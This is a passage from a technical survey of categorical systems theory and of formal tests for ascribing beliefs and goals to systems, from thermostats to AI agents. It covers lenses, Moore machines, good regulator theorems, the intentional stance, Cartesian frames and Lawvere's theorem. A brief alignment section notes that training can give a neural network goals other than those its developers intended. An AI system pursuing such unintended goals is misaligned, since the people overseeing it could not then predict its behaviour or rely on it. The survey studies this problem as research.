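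*Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2021) replied that the critique concerned an early formulation, and used the critique to discuss how the states of a system influence one another and how exact inference differs from approximate inference. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2022) examined the principle's assumptions in simple linear systems with noise, because hardly anyone had tried the principle on a concrete system. *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (Ramstead and Sakthivadivel, 2022) replied that this work had exposed an ambiguity in earlier equations, but disputed the 2022 paper's treatment of surprise and free energy.

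Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2021) raise a different objection in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. They argue that the free energy literature has changed the role of Markov blankets, which began as a technical device for reasoning about statistical models. As Baltieri (2021), one of the co-authors, summarises the argument, researchers now use blankets to define the boundary between an agent and its environment, as if they were real features of the world. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, agree that sliding from one use to the other is dangerous, but they see a continuum between the two.

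These criticisms don't affect the results about Bayesian lenses and statistical games, which are theorems of probability theory. Biehl and colleagues attack the step of extracting a model, a prior and an inference rule from equations of motion, but someone who builds a statistical game supplies all three directly. Because the theorems take these components as given, they provide no grounds for thinking that a particular brain or neural network contains them, and so they don't answer the critique. Showing that a physical system contains them requires a separate theory of when such a system counts as a Bayesian reasoner.

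The objection about Markov blankets largely applies to the categorical version too. Smithe describes his interfaces as a generalisation of the Markov blanket, and the modeller chooses where to draw these interfaces. This is not a problem for an artificial agent whose designer fixes its inputs and outputs. But if a researcher draws an interface around an animal, or around a program running on the same computer as its environment, the boundary is an assumption of the model, and the mathematics can't be used to confirm that it is real.

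### Tests on neurons

The experiments so far concern free energy, not its categorical form. Isomura and Friston (2018), in *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy*, stimulated cultured cortical cells with signals of known statistical structure and compared the responses with those of a simulated network that performs ideal inference. In *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023) gave cultured neurons stimuli that mixed two hidden sources. The review *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* calls the 2023 study the most direct evidence yet that such networks perform variational Bayesian inference.

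Even if that reading is right, the experiments did not test compositionality, because they compared each culture as a whole with a model of inference. To test it, an experimenter would have to fit models to two networks separately, connect the networks, and check whether the composition rule predicts what the pair then infers.

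## Interfaces, wiring and maps between systems

To predict what two connected networks will do, we need a description of each one on its own and a rule for connecting them. *Categorical systems theory* provides both for systems of any kind, including those that don't infer anything.

Libkind and Myers (2025), in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, assume that a system and its surroundings affect each other only through an *interface*, which can be described without describing what lies behind it. Connecting interfaces combines several systems into one. A *compositionality theorem* then lets us derive facts about the whole from facts about the parts and how they are connected. Libkind and Myers note that such a theorem often gives only some of the behaviours of the whole.

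### A thermostat and a room

*Moore machines* are among the simplest systems in the theory. A Moore machine has a set S of states, a set I of inputs, a set O of outputs, and two functions:

readout, r : S → O

update, u : S × I → S

At each step, the machine starts in state s, outputs r(s), receives an input i, and moves to state u(s, i).

Take a room whose state is its temperature T in whole degrees, which it also outputs. Its inputs are h, which is 1 if the heater is on and 0 if it is off, and w, which is 1 if the window is open and 0 if it is closed. The room loses one degree per step, loses another if the window is open, and gains two if the heater is on:

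T ↦ T + 2h − 1 − w

The thermostat's state is h, which it also outputs, and its input is T. It switches the heater on if T is 18 or less and off if T is 20 or more. At 19 it leaves the heater as it is.

A *wiring diagram* specifies where each input comes from. Here the room gets h from the thermostat and w from outside, and the thermostat gets T from the room. The whole also outputs T. The result is another Moore machine, with state (T, h), input w and output T. If it starts at 19 degrees with the heater off, and the window stays closed, it goes through these states:

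| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 19 | 18 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 20 | 19 |
| Heater | off | off | on | on | on | on | off | off | off |

Step 8 is the same as step 0, so the cycle repeats. The temperature falls to 17 although the thermostat reacts at 18, because an input can affect a Moore machine's output only by changing its state, which takes a step. *Wiring diagrams for Mealy machines* (D’Angelo, 2024) extends wiring diagrams to machines whose output also depends directly on the current input. An advantage of the Moore machine's delay is that any loop of wires gives a well-defined machine. A device that instantly outputs the opposite of its input has no consistent output when wired to itself, but a Moore machine that does the same thing one step later alternates between the two values.

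### Wiring as lens composition

A Moore machine is a lens from (S, S) to (O, I), with the readout as its forward map and the update as its backward map. A wiring diagram is also a lens. If it turns a machine with outputs O and inputs I into one with outputs P and inputs J, it consists of

forward: O → P

backward: O × J → I

The forward map computes the outer output from the inner outputs. The backward map computes the inner inputs from the inner outputs and the outer input. To join the thermostat and the room, we place the two machines side by side, so that O contains pairs (T, h), and then use this lens:

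forward: (T, h) ↦ T

backward: ((T, h), w) ↦ ((h, w), T)

The pair (h, w) goes to the room and T goes to the thermostat. Composing the side-by-side machine with this lens, by the usual rule for lenses, gives the update

((T, h), w) ↦ (T + 2h − 1 − w, the thermostat's next setting)

which is the update of the joined machine. Since the grouping doesn't matter when lenses compose, we get the same model of a house whether we connect each thermostat to its room first or wire everything at once.

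A wire can carry a value to several places or to none, but unlike a lens, it can't compute anything. Libkind and Myers give an example with *parity counters*, machines that show 0 or 1, flip when they receive a 1 and stay the same when they receive a 0. They feed the output of one parity counter into another and describe the result as a counter modulo 4. With a constant input of 1, it runs through 00, 10, 01 and 11 and back to 00. But a counter should stay where it is when it receives a 0, and this machine moves from 10 to 11, because the second digit's counter still receives the 1 shown by the first digit's counter. To repair it, we can send the second digit's counter the product of the outer input and the first digit, which a lens can compute in its backward map but a wiring diagram can't.

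### An agent and its world

*Double Categories of Open Dynamical Systems (Extended Abstract)* (Myers, 2020) covers random systems by letting the update return a probability distribution over next states. This includes the *partially observable Markov decision process*, the usual model of an AI agent's world. The agent's actions are the inputs, and its observations are the outputs. Suppose the heater fails to heat 10% of the time. At 18 degrees, with the heater on and the window closed, the next temperature is 19 with probability 0.9 and 17 with probability 0.1. If the display shows only "cold" or "warm", the agent can't tell these temperatures apart. We can also model a noisy sensor by including its latest reading in the state and having the update draw that reading at random.

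The agent is a second machine, with observations as inputs and actions as outputs. Its state is its memory. A wiring diagram connects the agent to the world in the same way that it connects the thermostat to the room.

Differential equations fit the same form if the update returns a rate of change instead of a next state. Myers builds the standard predator–prey model by joining a system for a rabbit population to one for a fox population. The rate at which foxes eat rabbits is an input to the rabbit system, and the wiring sets it in proportion to the number of foxes. The wiring likewise makes the foxes' birth rate depend on the number of rabbits.

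### Inputs that depend on the output

A Moore machine accepts the same inputs in every state, but some systems accept different inputs in different states. A locked phone, for example, accepts a passcode but not a text message. *Poly* (Spivak, 2020) allows for this by writing interfaces as polynomials. Each possible output contributes a term y^A, where A is the set of inputs that the machine accepts while it shows that output.

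Suppose a heater can show "ready", "fault" or "scrapped". When ready, it accepts "on" and "off". After a fault it accepts only "reset", and once scrapped it accepts nothing. Its interface is

y² + y + 1

where the exponents 2, 1 and 0 count the permitted inputs. This is a *polynomial functor* because we can substitute a set for y. If we substitute the heater's set of states, an element of the result is an output together with a next state for each input permitted there. A machine with this interface is a function that assigns such an element to every state.

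If the same inputs are permitted at every output, the polynomial is Oy^I. A map from a polynomial p to a polynomial q chooses an output of q for each output of p, then translates every input q permits at the chosen output back into one p permits at the original output. Between polynomials of the form Oy^I, these maps are exactly lenses. In more general polynomials, the permitted inputs can depend on the output. If a heater does not accept "on" while showing "fault", a wiring that sends "on" in that state is not a valid map, so the error shows up before anyone runs the system.

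The connections can change too. In one of Spivak's examples, a company outputs its choice between two suppliers, and the backward map delivers the chosen supplier's goods. In another, a material's bonds break under too much force. However, as with open games, the modeller has to list every possible arrangement in advance. *Polynomial Functors* (2023) also composes interfaces in time, so that a machine can show an output, receive an input and show another output that depends on that input, all before updating its state.

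### Maps between systems

Joining systems doesn't tell us whether a simple model correctly describes a complicated system, or whether a system ever settles down. To answer these questions, we need to compare one system with another. A *map* from one Moore machine to another consists of three functions. The function x translates states, a translates outputs, and b translates inputs, possibly depending on the current output. They must satisfy

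r₂(x(s)) = a(r₁(s))

u₂(x(s), b(r₁(s), i)) = x(u₁(s, i))

for every state s and input i of the first machine. In other words, translating before or after a step gives the same result.

The heating system, for example, maps to a parity counter. We send even temperatures to 0 and odd ones to 1, ignore the heater, and treat a closed window as input 1 and an open window as input 0. This works because the temperature changes by one degree when the window is closed, and by zero or two when it is open. The parity counter is a *coarse-graining* of the heating system, meaning a simpler model that omits most of the detail but is accurate about what remains.

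A *steady state* is a map from a machine with only one state. Because maps compose, any steady state of the heating system would give a steady state of the parity counter. With the window closed, the counter receives 1 and flips at every step, so it has no steady state. The heating system therefore never settles while the window is closed, whatever its starting temperature.

A trajectory of a machine is also a map, from a clock to that machine. The clock has states 0, 1, 2 and so on, shows its current state, and advances by one at each tick. The map picks a state of the machine for each time, together with inputs that take the machine through those states in order. The table of temperatures above is the beginning of one such map, and the repeating cycle is a map from a clock with eight states.

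Myers's main theorem is that we can find steady states, trajectories or cycles of the parts first and then match them along the wires, and get the same answer as if we had joined the parts first. For steady states, the calculation goes as follows:

- The room is steady only if the heater is on and the window is open.
- The thermostat is steady with the heater on if the temperature is at most 19, and with the heater off if it is at least 19.
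- For both to be steady with the same h and T, the window must be open, the heater on, and the temperature at most 19.

If we tabulate how many steady states each machine has for each input and output, we can calculate the table for the joined machines by multiplying matching entries and summing over the hidden wires. Myers calls this kind of calculation "matrix arithmetic" and generalises an earlier result of Spivak's on steady states.

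The theorem requires the machine we map from to show its entire state, as the clock does. Capucci (2025), in *Representable Behaviour in Double Categorical Systems Theory*, proves that for Moore machines the match is exact only if different states give different outputs and every output occurs. Suppose we look for cycles of length two that appear constant from outside. A parity counter that receives only 1s has no such cycle, because its display alternates. If we cover the display, the counter has two such cycles, one starting from 0 and one from 1. Capucci calls this a generative effect, since the wired system has behaviours that we can't find by applying the same test to the part alone.

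### Two kinds of arrow

An ordinary category has one kind of arrow, but here we need one for connections and another for maps. A *double category* has both kinds, along with squares that record when arrows of the two kinds are compatible. In Libkind and Myers's double operadic theory of systems (DOTS), the objects are interfaces. A *loose* arrow is a way of connecting interfaces, such as a lens, and a *tight* arrow is a map from one interface to another. Each system has an interface, and each map of systems includes a map of their interfaces.

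For example, suppose an engineer builds a more detailed model of the room that also tracks humidity but still shows only the temperature. If forgetting the humidity is a map to the simple room, then connecting the same thermostat to both rooms gives a map from the detailed heating system to the simple one, with nothing further to check. This map sends every trajectory of the detailed system to a trajectory of the simple one. If the window is closed and the simple system starts at 19 degrees with the heater off, its temperature never goes above 21 degrees, so the same is true of the detailed system.

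Some earlier frameworks could compose systems but had no maps between them, and others allowed maps only between systems with the same interface. Both restrictions rule out treating trajectories and most steady states as maps. A trajectory of a heating system, for example, is a map to it from a clock, which has a different interface.

DOTS doesn't fix one definition of a system. Instead, Libkind and Myers define a *systems theory* as a set of answers to six questions. They work out the answers in detail for Moore machines and for Petri nets:

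| Question | Moore machines | Petri nets |
|---|---|---|
| What is a system? | States with a readout and an update | A Petri net with some places exposed |
| What is an interface? | A set of outputs and a set of inputs | A set of ports |
| How can interfaces connect? | Through lenses, including wiring diagrams | Through diagrams that merge ports |
| How do connected systems compose? | By composition of lenses | By gluing the nets at merged ports |
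| What is a map between systems? | A translation that respects readout and update | A translation of places and transitions that respects the net and its ports |
| When do maps compose along a connection? | When the translations agree with the lenses | When the translations agree with the merging |

Gluing a Petri net for infection to one for recovery, at the place for infected people, gives a model of an epidemic. A map that merges recovered people with susceptible ones turns it into a model of a disease that leaves no immunity. Myers's *Doctrines of Dynamical Systems* groups such theories by how their systems join. Systems can set inputs through lenses, plug ports together, or share variables, as two components at the same voltage do in a circuit.

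An *operad* is a collection of operations that plug into one another, as wiring diagrams do when nested. Despite the name DOTS, Libkind and Myers work mainly with double categories rather than double operads. They conjecture that the two approaches are equivalent under certain conditions, but leave the comparison for later.

Lambert, Myers and Patterson (2026) report in *Twisted double functors and loosely discrete opfibrations* that Myers's 2020 version also had a technical flaw. It treated variable sharing as strictly associative, but joining three systems in one order gives states of the form ((a, b), c), and joining them in the other gives (a, (b, c)), which correspond but are not equal. Libkind and Myers avoided the problem in 2025 with a different construction, and Lambert and colleagues have developed a kind of functor that repairs the original approach. They translate between the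 two solutions in both directions and conjecture that each translation undoes the other.

### Random clocks and logics of specification

Until recently, the theory had no satisfactory account of trajectories for random machines. Wang (2025), in *Nondeterministic Behaviours in Double Categorical Systems Theory*, noted problems with the earlier definitions. A map from an ordinary clock fixes the next state, so it can't describe a heater that fails 10% of the time.

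*Clock systems for stochastic and non-deterministic categorical systems theories* (Lynch, Myers and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a clock that produces a random seed at each tick and keeps a list of all the seeds so far. A map from this clock assigns a state to every list. If the seeds are numbers from 1 to 10, for example, the heater could fail whenever the seed is 10. For a closely related clock, the paper proves that the maps are exactly the random processes that follow the machine's probabilities. It also defines a clock for machines whose next state is undetermined and has no probabilities. There is no standard definition to compare this one with, and the paper leaves readers to judge whether it is useful. The work on random systems in continuous time is unfinished, as is the work on systems whose probabilities are known only imprecisely.

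Other recent work treats specifications as systems. In the theory that Siqueira (2025), in *Double-functorial representation of regular hyperdoctrines*, describes, a system is a list of variables with a condition on them. Systems join by sharing variables. Sharing corresponds to "and", and hiding a variable corresponds to "there exists". We can describe the steady states of the heating system this way:

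there is an h such that 2h − 1 − w = 0, and the thermostat keeps the setting h at temperature T

Solving this gives w = 1 and T ≤ 19, as before.

Siqueira's result covers *regular logic*, which builds conditions with "and" and "there exists" but not with "or", "not" or "if … then". Siqueira leaves first-order and other stronger logics to future work. In *Hyperdoctrines in DOTS*, a Topos Institute seminar talk, Nachmany reported that this work was under way and listed as another next step worked examples showing that a certificate for a particular Moore machine holds exactly when the machine has the intended property. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) shows that Moore machines with certain safety certificates are themselves Moore machines in a category where each set comes with a condition on its elements.

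### No built-in goals

None of the six questions is about goals, beliefs or preferences. In Myers's account of decision processes, reward is an optional number that the update can return. A thermostat that turned the heater on above 20 degrees and off below 18 would have the same interface as the ordinary one, and would also be a Moore machine. If the window is open and the heater is on when the room is at 12 degrees, the room stays at 12 degrees, which in the theory is a steady state like any other.

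Joining machines also erases the boundary between them. The heating system's states are pairs (T, h), and the composite does not mark h as a controller's memory or T as a fact about the controller's surroundings. *Structured Active Inference (Extended Abstract)* (2024) builds agents on a systems theory of this kind, but it has to add the generative model and the controller. Likewise, we have to supply an interpretation of the thermostat's states before we can say that it wants the room to be at 19 degrees or believes that the room is too cold.

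## When a physical system can be read as having beliefs and goals

The equations for a neural network, like those for the thermostat, contain no terms for beliefs or goals. But alignment researchers want to know what an AI system believes and what it is trying to achieve, so they need a rule for when such descriptions are justified. The lack of such a rule was the central issue in the dispute over the free energy principle.

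The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we take the *intentional stance* towards a system, treating it as a rational agent, when this predicts its behaviour better than a physical description does. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, instead assume that we know the physical dynamics and check whether the beliefs and goals we ascribe to the system are consistent with those dynamics at every step.

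### A counter that estimates a coin's bias

The test for beliefs comes from Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*. An *interpretation map* ψ takes each state y of a machine to a probability distribution over some hidden variable, which we read as the machine's belief. The reading also includes a model φ, which gives the probability of each input s for each value h of the hidden variable. If the hidden variable stays fixed and the machine isn't random, the reading is consistent when

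ψ(h | u(y, s)) = φ(s | h) ψ(h | y) / (the sum of φ(s | h′) ψ(h′ | y) over all h′)

where u(y, s) is the state that follows y after input s. The left side is the belief we ascribe to the machine's next state, and the right side is what Bayes' rule gives. The general definition, which the paper writes as an equation between string diagrams, also covers random machines and hidden variables that change.

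Suppose a counter starts at 0, adds 1 for each head and subtracts 1 for each tail. We can read it as working out which of two coins someone is tossing, one that lands heads 75% of the time or one that lands heads 25% of the time. When the count is k, the map from counts to beliefs gives the first coin a probability of 3^k / (1 + 3^k). At k = 1 this is 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. By Bayes' rule, another head multiplies the odds by 3, to 9 to 1, or 90%. The map also assigns 90% to k = 2, so counting and Bayesian updating agree.

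Nothing in the counter picks out these two coins, however. If the coins land heads 60% and 40% of the time, replacing 3 with 1.5 in the formula gives another consistent reading:

| Count | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the heads-biased coin, 75/25 reading | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 96% |
| Belief in the heads-biased coin, 60/40 reading | 40% | 50% | 60% | 69% | 77% |

Two readings of a machine can conflict more sharply than this, even when the machine updates its beliefs correctly under both. Virgo and colleagues describe a second machine that counts heads and tails separately, which we can read as estimating a bias anywhere from 0 to 1. If it starts with no preference between biases, then after 60 heads and 58 tails it is about 97% sure that the coin lands heads between 40% and 60% of the time. The two counts also determine their difference, so there is a map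 from this machine to the simple counter, and any reading of the counter also applies to this machine. The difference here is 2, so under the 75/25 reading the same machine in the same state is 90% sure that the coin lands heads 75% of the time.

The test depends only on the machine's own dynamics, so the beliefs don't have to be true. The machine can be read as having beliefs about a coin even if there is no coin and its inputs come from someone pressing a button. If an input is impossible under the reading, any belief can follow it, because Bayes' rule doesn't define an update in that case.

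The test is very strict about rare transitions. Virgo and colleagues show that if every state can follow every other after any input, however rarely, the only consistent readings assign the same belief to every state. A counter with a one-in-a-billion chance of jumping to any value would lose all its interesting readings. Real hardware makes errors, so applying the idea to it would require an approximate version of the test, which they leave for later.

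### Adding goals

Biehl and Virgo use the partially observable Markov decision process from the previous section to extend the test to goals. A machine counts as solving such a problem if we can assign beliefs to its states that update consistently, and if its output in each state is the best action given the belief assigned to that state. The machine never observes the rewards, which are only part of our interpretation. To show that such machines exist, they build one from a decision problem that Sondik solved in 1978. Its state is a number between 0 and 1, which we interpret as a probability, and its output changes when that number crosses 0.1188.

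Suppose our counter sounds an alarm whenever the count is 2 or more. We can read it as trying to warn someone that the coin is heads-biased. Under the 75/25 reading, the odds of that are 3 to 1 at a count of 1, when it stays silent, and 9 to 1 at a count of 2, when it sounds the alarm. This policy is best if a false alarm is, say, 5 times as bad as a missed one. Under the 60/40 reading, the odds are only 1.5 to 1 and 2.25 to 1, so the same policy is best if a false alarm is twice as bad. The machine's dynamics therefore fit both a confident agent that is very averse to false alarms and a less confident agent that is less averse to them.

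### Judging by behaviour alone

If we can't see inside a system, we have only its behaviour to go on. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) describes the approach for cognitive scientists, and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives the definitions and proofs. They represent behaviour as a *transducer*, which gives the probability of each possible next output and, for every output and input that may follow, another transducer for the behaviour from then on. This definition has no starting case to build up from, so the second paper uses *coinduction*, a method of reasoning about things that unfold forever, such as the endlessly repeated games discussed earlier.

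A *teleo-environment* is an imagined environment that also produces a success signal the system can't see. It represents beliefs and a goal, which we may ascribe to the system if no other behaviour would be more likely to succeed at least once in that environment. Every system passes this test for some teleo-environment, such as one where success is equally likely whatever the system does.

Requiring the system's behaviour to be the only optimal one does not exclude such empty readings for deterministic systems. McGregor and colleagues prove that every deterministic system meets this condition and that no other system does. For any deterministic system, they construct an environment in which each step brings success with probability 3/4 as long as the system keeps to its actual behaviour. Any departure leads to a "doom" environment, where it never succeeds. The actual behaviour eventually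 succeeds with probability 1, but a system that departs at the first step fails at least a quarter of the time. Random behaviour is never the only optimum, because it is a mixture of other behaviours, at least one of which does at least as well.

This is a problem for attempts to detect agents by their behaviour, because a system only needs to be deterministic to be uniquely optimal for some goal. A clock would qualify, as would a language model that always picks its most probable next word.

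Beliefs inferred from a system's behaviour can also partly reflect its goals. Suppose a system gains nothing from succeeding more than once. Its first step succeeds with probability 0.9, but the system can't tell whether it did. If the step succeeded, action A would now bring a second success, and if it failed, action B would bring the first. A has a 90% chance of working, but its success would be worth nothing, so the system should choose B. It then acts as if it were certain that the first step failed. McGregor and colleagues call the corresponding update rule *value-laden filtering*, because it conditions on both the system's observations and the assumption that it hasn't yet succeeded. They show that a different reading, in which success can occur only once, restores ordinary Bayesian updating.

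Limited memory causes a further problem. Suppose an absent-minded driver has to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether they have already passed the first. Always exiting means leaving too early, and never exiting means missing both, so the best policy is to take each exit with probability one half. McGregor and colleagues find that, for a version of this problem, no ascription of beliefs and goals to the driver updates by value-laden filtering.

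### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." By a model they meant something like the coarse-grainings of the previous section, a simpler system whose state changes in step with the original's. Their theorem covered only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex".

*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) restates a related result from control theory, the *internal model principle*, in the language of categorical systems theory. The principle applies to a controller that always eventually brings the system to its target and then runs without responding to what it controls. Such a controller is a coarse-graining of the whole system. To conclude that it models the environment in particular, one must also assume that each state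 of the environment occurs with only one state of everything else, an assumption the paper describes as hard to justify.

Baltieri and colleagues turn this kind of model into a belief by mapping each controller state to the set of world states that correspond to it. They prove that these beliefs update consistently, in a version of Bayesian filtering that tracks which states are possible instead of how probable they are. The filtering is very simple, because observations never affect the beliefs and the beliefs for different controller states never overlap. The construction doesn't apply to the thermostat from the previous section, because the thermostat has to keep responding to the temperature.

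Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, drop these assumptions. They take an agent with states X and an environment with states Y, both deterministic and moving in discrete steps. The agent need not see the whole environment. An observer chooses a *good set* G of pairs (x, y), which represents the goal. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set R of pairs that is not empty, lies inside G, and is impossible to leave once entered. The belief and the goal for each agent state x are then

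belief(x) = all y such that (x, y) is in R

goal(x) = all y such that (x, y) is in G

After the agent acts and receives an input, its new belief must include every environment state that is still possible. It may also include others, which amounts to forgetting. By the theorem, R meets the three conditions exactly when these beliefs update consistently, at least one is not empty, and each lies within the goal for its state. So an agent regulates its environment exactly when we can read it as having a model of that environment and always believing that its goal is met.

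The proof matches the conditions one by one. R lies inside G exactly when every belief lies within the corresponding goal, and R is impossible to leave exactly when the beliefs update consistently.

We can check this on the thermostat. With the window closed, the heating system repeats a cycle of eight states, which we can take as R. In this cycle, the heater is off at 18, 19, 20 and 21 degrees, and on at 17, 18, 19 and 20. So "off" represents the belief that the room is between 18 and 21 degrees, and "on" the belief that it is between 17 and 20. If the heater is off and the thermostat receives the input 18, the room must be cooling to 17. The thermostat then switches the heater on, and the new belief includes 17, as required. The thermostat doesn't store the exact temperature, but it stores enough information to control the heater correctly.

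The heater setting isn't a simplified copy of the room, because "off" is sometimes followed by "off" and sometimes by "on", depending on the temperature. Conant and Ashby wanted the regulator to behave like the system, but the new theorem only requires the regulator's states to stand for possibilities about the system.

### Rocks, thermostats and flames

The theorem applies to every good regulator, including some that seem unlikely to have beliefs. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which keeps a door open without having any dynamics of its own. The doorstop has only one state, so it can be read as having only one belief, that the door is in one of the states from which it will stay open. They call this reading trivial and see no need to take it seriously. They place a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue, at the other extreme. Most systems lie somewhere in between,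 and the paper doesn't define a measure of how trivial a reading is.

Some silly readings remain even if we dismiss as trivial those whose belief never changes. For example, if a rock cools overnight without returning to an earlier temperature, the 2021 definition allows us to match its successive temperatures to successive positions in a recorded chess game. We can use a model in which the game always continues as recorded and the inputs carry no information about it. Under this reading, the rock has changing beliefs about the game, and they update perfectly. The definition doesn't require beliefs to respond to evidence, and the rock's don't.

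The thermostat does respond to evidence, but its goal is unclear because it counts as a good regulator for any good set that contains the eight states of the cycle. The goal could be to keep the room between 17 and 21 degrees, or to save fuel by never heating the room above 20. With the window open, the steady state at 12 degrees from the previous section also makes the thermostat a good regulator of a 12-degree room, because the definition requires only that regulation succeed from some starting state.

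López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) argue in *A Matter of Time* that this kind of test is too weak. They point out that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable behaviour. They argue that if an observer can ascribe agency wherever there is a preferred state, the concept no longer distinguishes norms that a system generates for itself from those that a user imposes on it. They would reserve "agency" for systems that anticipate possible futures and adjust how they interact with their environment accordingly.

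The intentional stance papers are about the sense in which a thermostat behaves like an agent, not a claim that it truly is one. Virgo and colleagues accept that the beliefs and goals belong to the observer as much as to the system. For safety, what a system will do may matter more than where its norms came from, because a weapon with an imposed goal is still dangerous.

### What this means for finding an AI system's goal

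The choice between consistent readings of an AI system matters when we use a goal to predict behaviour we haven't seen, or what the system will do after someone changes it. If we knew what the system would do in every situation, the choice wouldn't matter, because all the consistent readings would describe the same behaviour.

Suppose an engineer replaces our alarm's counter with a better detector but keeps the goal. If the detector gives odds of 3 to 1 that the coin is biased towards heads, a machine that treats a false alarm as 5 times as bad as a missed bias stays silent, while one that treats it as twice as bad sounds the alarm. We could not have told from the old machine which of these goals it had. The same problem would arise with an AI system that learns more about the world while keeping its goal.

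*Inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from behaviour, usually takes the environment as known. This removes some of the ambiguity, but only by assuming that the system has the beliefs about the environment that the researcher supplies. The classical theorems of decision theory leave less ambiguity because they start from an agent's preferences, which determine its utilities up to fairly simple transformations. McGregor and colleagues start from behaviour instead, and find that the possible readings can be "of very different character".

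Access to a system's internal states makes it possible to refute a proposed reading. For example, if our alarm sounded at a count of 2 but not at 3, we could no longer read it as using either pair of coins to warn about a bias towards heads. An auditor could test a claim about an AI system's goal in the same way, although so far the method handles only exact updating and perfectly optimal action. Passing the test would show only that the claimed goal is possible, since other goals might also pass.

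Choosing among the readings that pass would require a way to rank them. One such reading says that an agent believes any departure from its actual behaviour means doom. McGregor and colleagues suspect that this is not a very useful explanation of a real agent, but their framework doesn't rank it below any other. They think bounded rationality may provide a way to do so. Virgo and colleagues suggest numerical scores for comparing an observer's choices, and note that any preference for one reading may have to rest on something outside the system, such as its designer's intention. The designer's intention works for a thermostat. It is less reliable for a trained neural network, because training selects for behaviour that earns reward, and goals other than the one the developers intended can produce that behaviour.

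## Embedded and self-referential agents

An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, and nobody decides for it where it ends and the rest of the world begins, as an engineer does for a thermostat. A full model of its world would also have to include the agent itself, and that world may contain copies or predictors of the agent whose behaviour mirrors its choice. Compositional methods handle some of these problems better than others, so we discuss them separately.

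### Many boundaries for one world

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) starts from a set W of possible worlds instead of a boundary. A *Cartesian frame* over W consists of a set A of options for an agent, a set E of states of its environment, and a function that gives a world a · e for every option a and state e. It amounts to a table with a world in each cell. Mathematicians call these tables *Chu spaces*. Hirsh records that de Paiva also used them in her lecture at the 2021 summit.

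Suppose Ann controls a heater and Bob controls a window in the same room. Ann's frame is

| | Window open | Window closed |
|---|---|---|
| Heater on | mild | hot |
| Heater off | freezing | cool |

If we swap the table's rows and columns, Bob becomes the agent and Ann becomes part of his environment. We can also treat the two as a team that has four options and an environment with only one state. For an onlooker who controls nothing, the table has one row and four columns. All four frames divide up the same four worlds.

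A system with a fixed interface allows only one of these divisions. To treat Bob as part of the controller, an engineer would have to build a new system with a new interface, and the new system would contain no record of the old boundary. Frames over W are all objects of one category, so we can compare the divisions.

A *morphism* from (A, E, ·) to (B, F, ⋆) is a pair of functions, g : A → B and h : F → E, such that

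a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f

for every a in A and f in F. As in a lens, one function goes forward and the other goes back. The equation means that the second agent can imitate the first: in environment f, the option g(a) leads to the same world as a does in environment h(f).

There are two morphisms from Ann's frame to the team's. In both, the team copies what Ann does with the heater, leaving the window open in one and closed in the other. There is no morphism from the team's frame to Ann's, because the team can guarantee a mild room and Ann can't. There is also none between Ann's frame and Bob's in either direction.

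Garrabrant and colleagues define subagents using a frame ⊥ whose agent picks a world from W. A morphism from a frame C to ⊥ amounts to choosing one state of C's environment. C is a *subagent* of D if every morphism from C to ⊥ can be written as a morphism from C to D followed by one from D to ⊥. Ann's frame has two morphisms to ⊥, one for each position of the window, and both can be written this way with the team's frame as D, so Ann is a subagent of the team.

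Ann is a *multiplicative* subagent, because we get her frame by moving the rest of the team into the environment. An *additive* subagent has the same environment but fewer options. If Ann promises to leave the heater on, her later self is an additive subagent of her earlier self. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that we can get every subagent by first removing some options and then moving part of the remaining choice into the environment.

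Whether one agent is a subagent of another depends on how much detail the worlds contain. Suppose we record only whether the room is comfortable, and count mild and cool as comfortable. Replacing the detailed world in every cell with its coarse version defines a functor from frames over the four detailed worlds to frames over the two coarse ones. Ann's and Bob's tables now match after relabelling, so each is a subagent of the other, which neither was with the detailed worlds.

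Within any one frame, the agent is still separate from its environment and can choose any row regardless of the column. This is the "dualistic" picture that Demski and Garrabrant criticised. Cartesian frames let us move between such pictures, but we still need them. They also don't determine which frames contain something worth calling an agent, since the onlooker's frame is as valid as Ann's. The paper has no probabilities, so we can't yet use it to state that an agent maximises expected utility. Garrabrant and colleagues also ask how much a team suffers when some members have different values, but they don't answer this.

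### A table of one's own predictions

In 1969 F. William Lawvere found a pattern common to many arguments about self-reference. Suppose each agent in a set A can read a description of any agent in A and then produce an output from a set B. Write E(a, x) for what a does after reading about x. The table E is *complete* if every function from A to B is some agent's row. *Lawvere's fixed-point theorem* states that if E is complete, every function g : B → B has a *fixed point*, an output b with g(b) = b. The proof takes three steps:

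1. Define a function h by h(x) = g(E(x, x)).
2. Because the table is complete, some agent a has h as its row, so E(a, x) = h(x) for every x.
3. Set x = a. Then E(a, a) = h(a) = g(E(a, a)), so E(a, a) is a fixed point of g.

Now let the outputs be C and D, and let g swap them. This g has no fixed point, so no complete table exists. To apply this to self-prediction, suppose an agent stores a table that predicts what it would do under each policy it might adopt. Three policies, a, b and c, might give

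| | Reading about a | Reading about b | Reading about c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy a | C | D | C |
| Policy b | C | C | D |
| Policy c | D | D | D |

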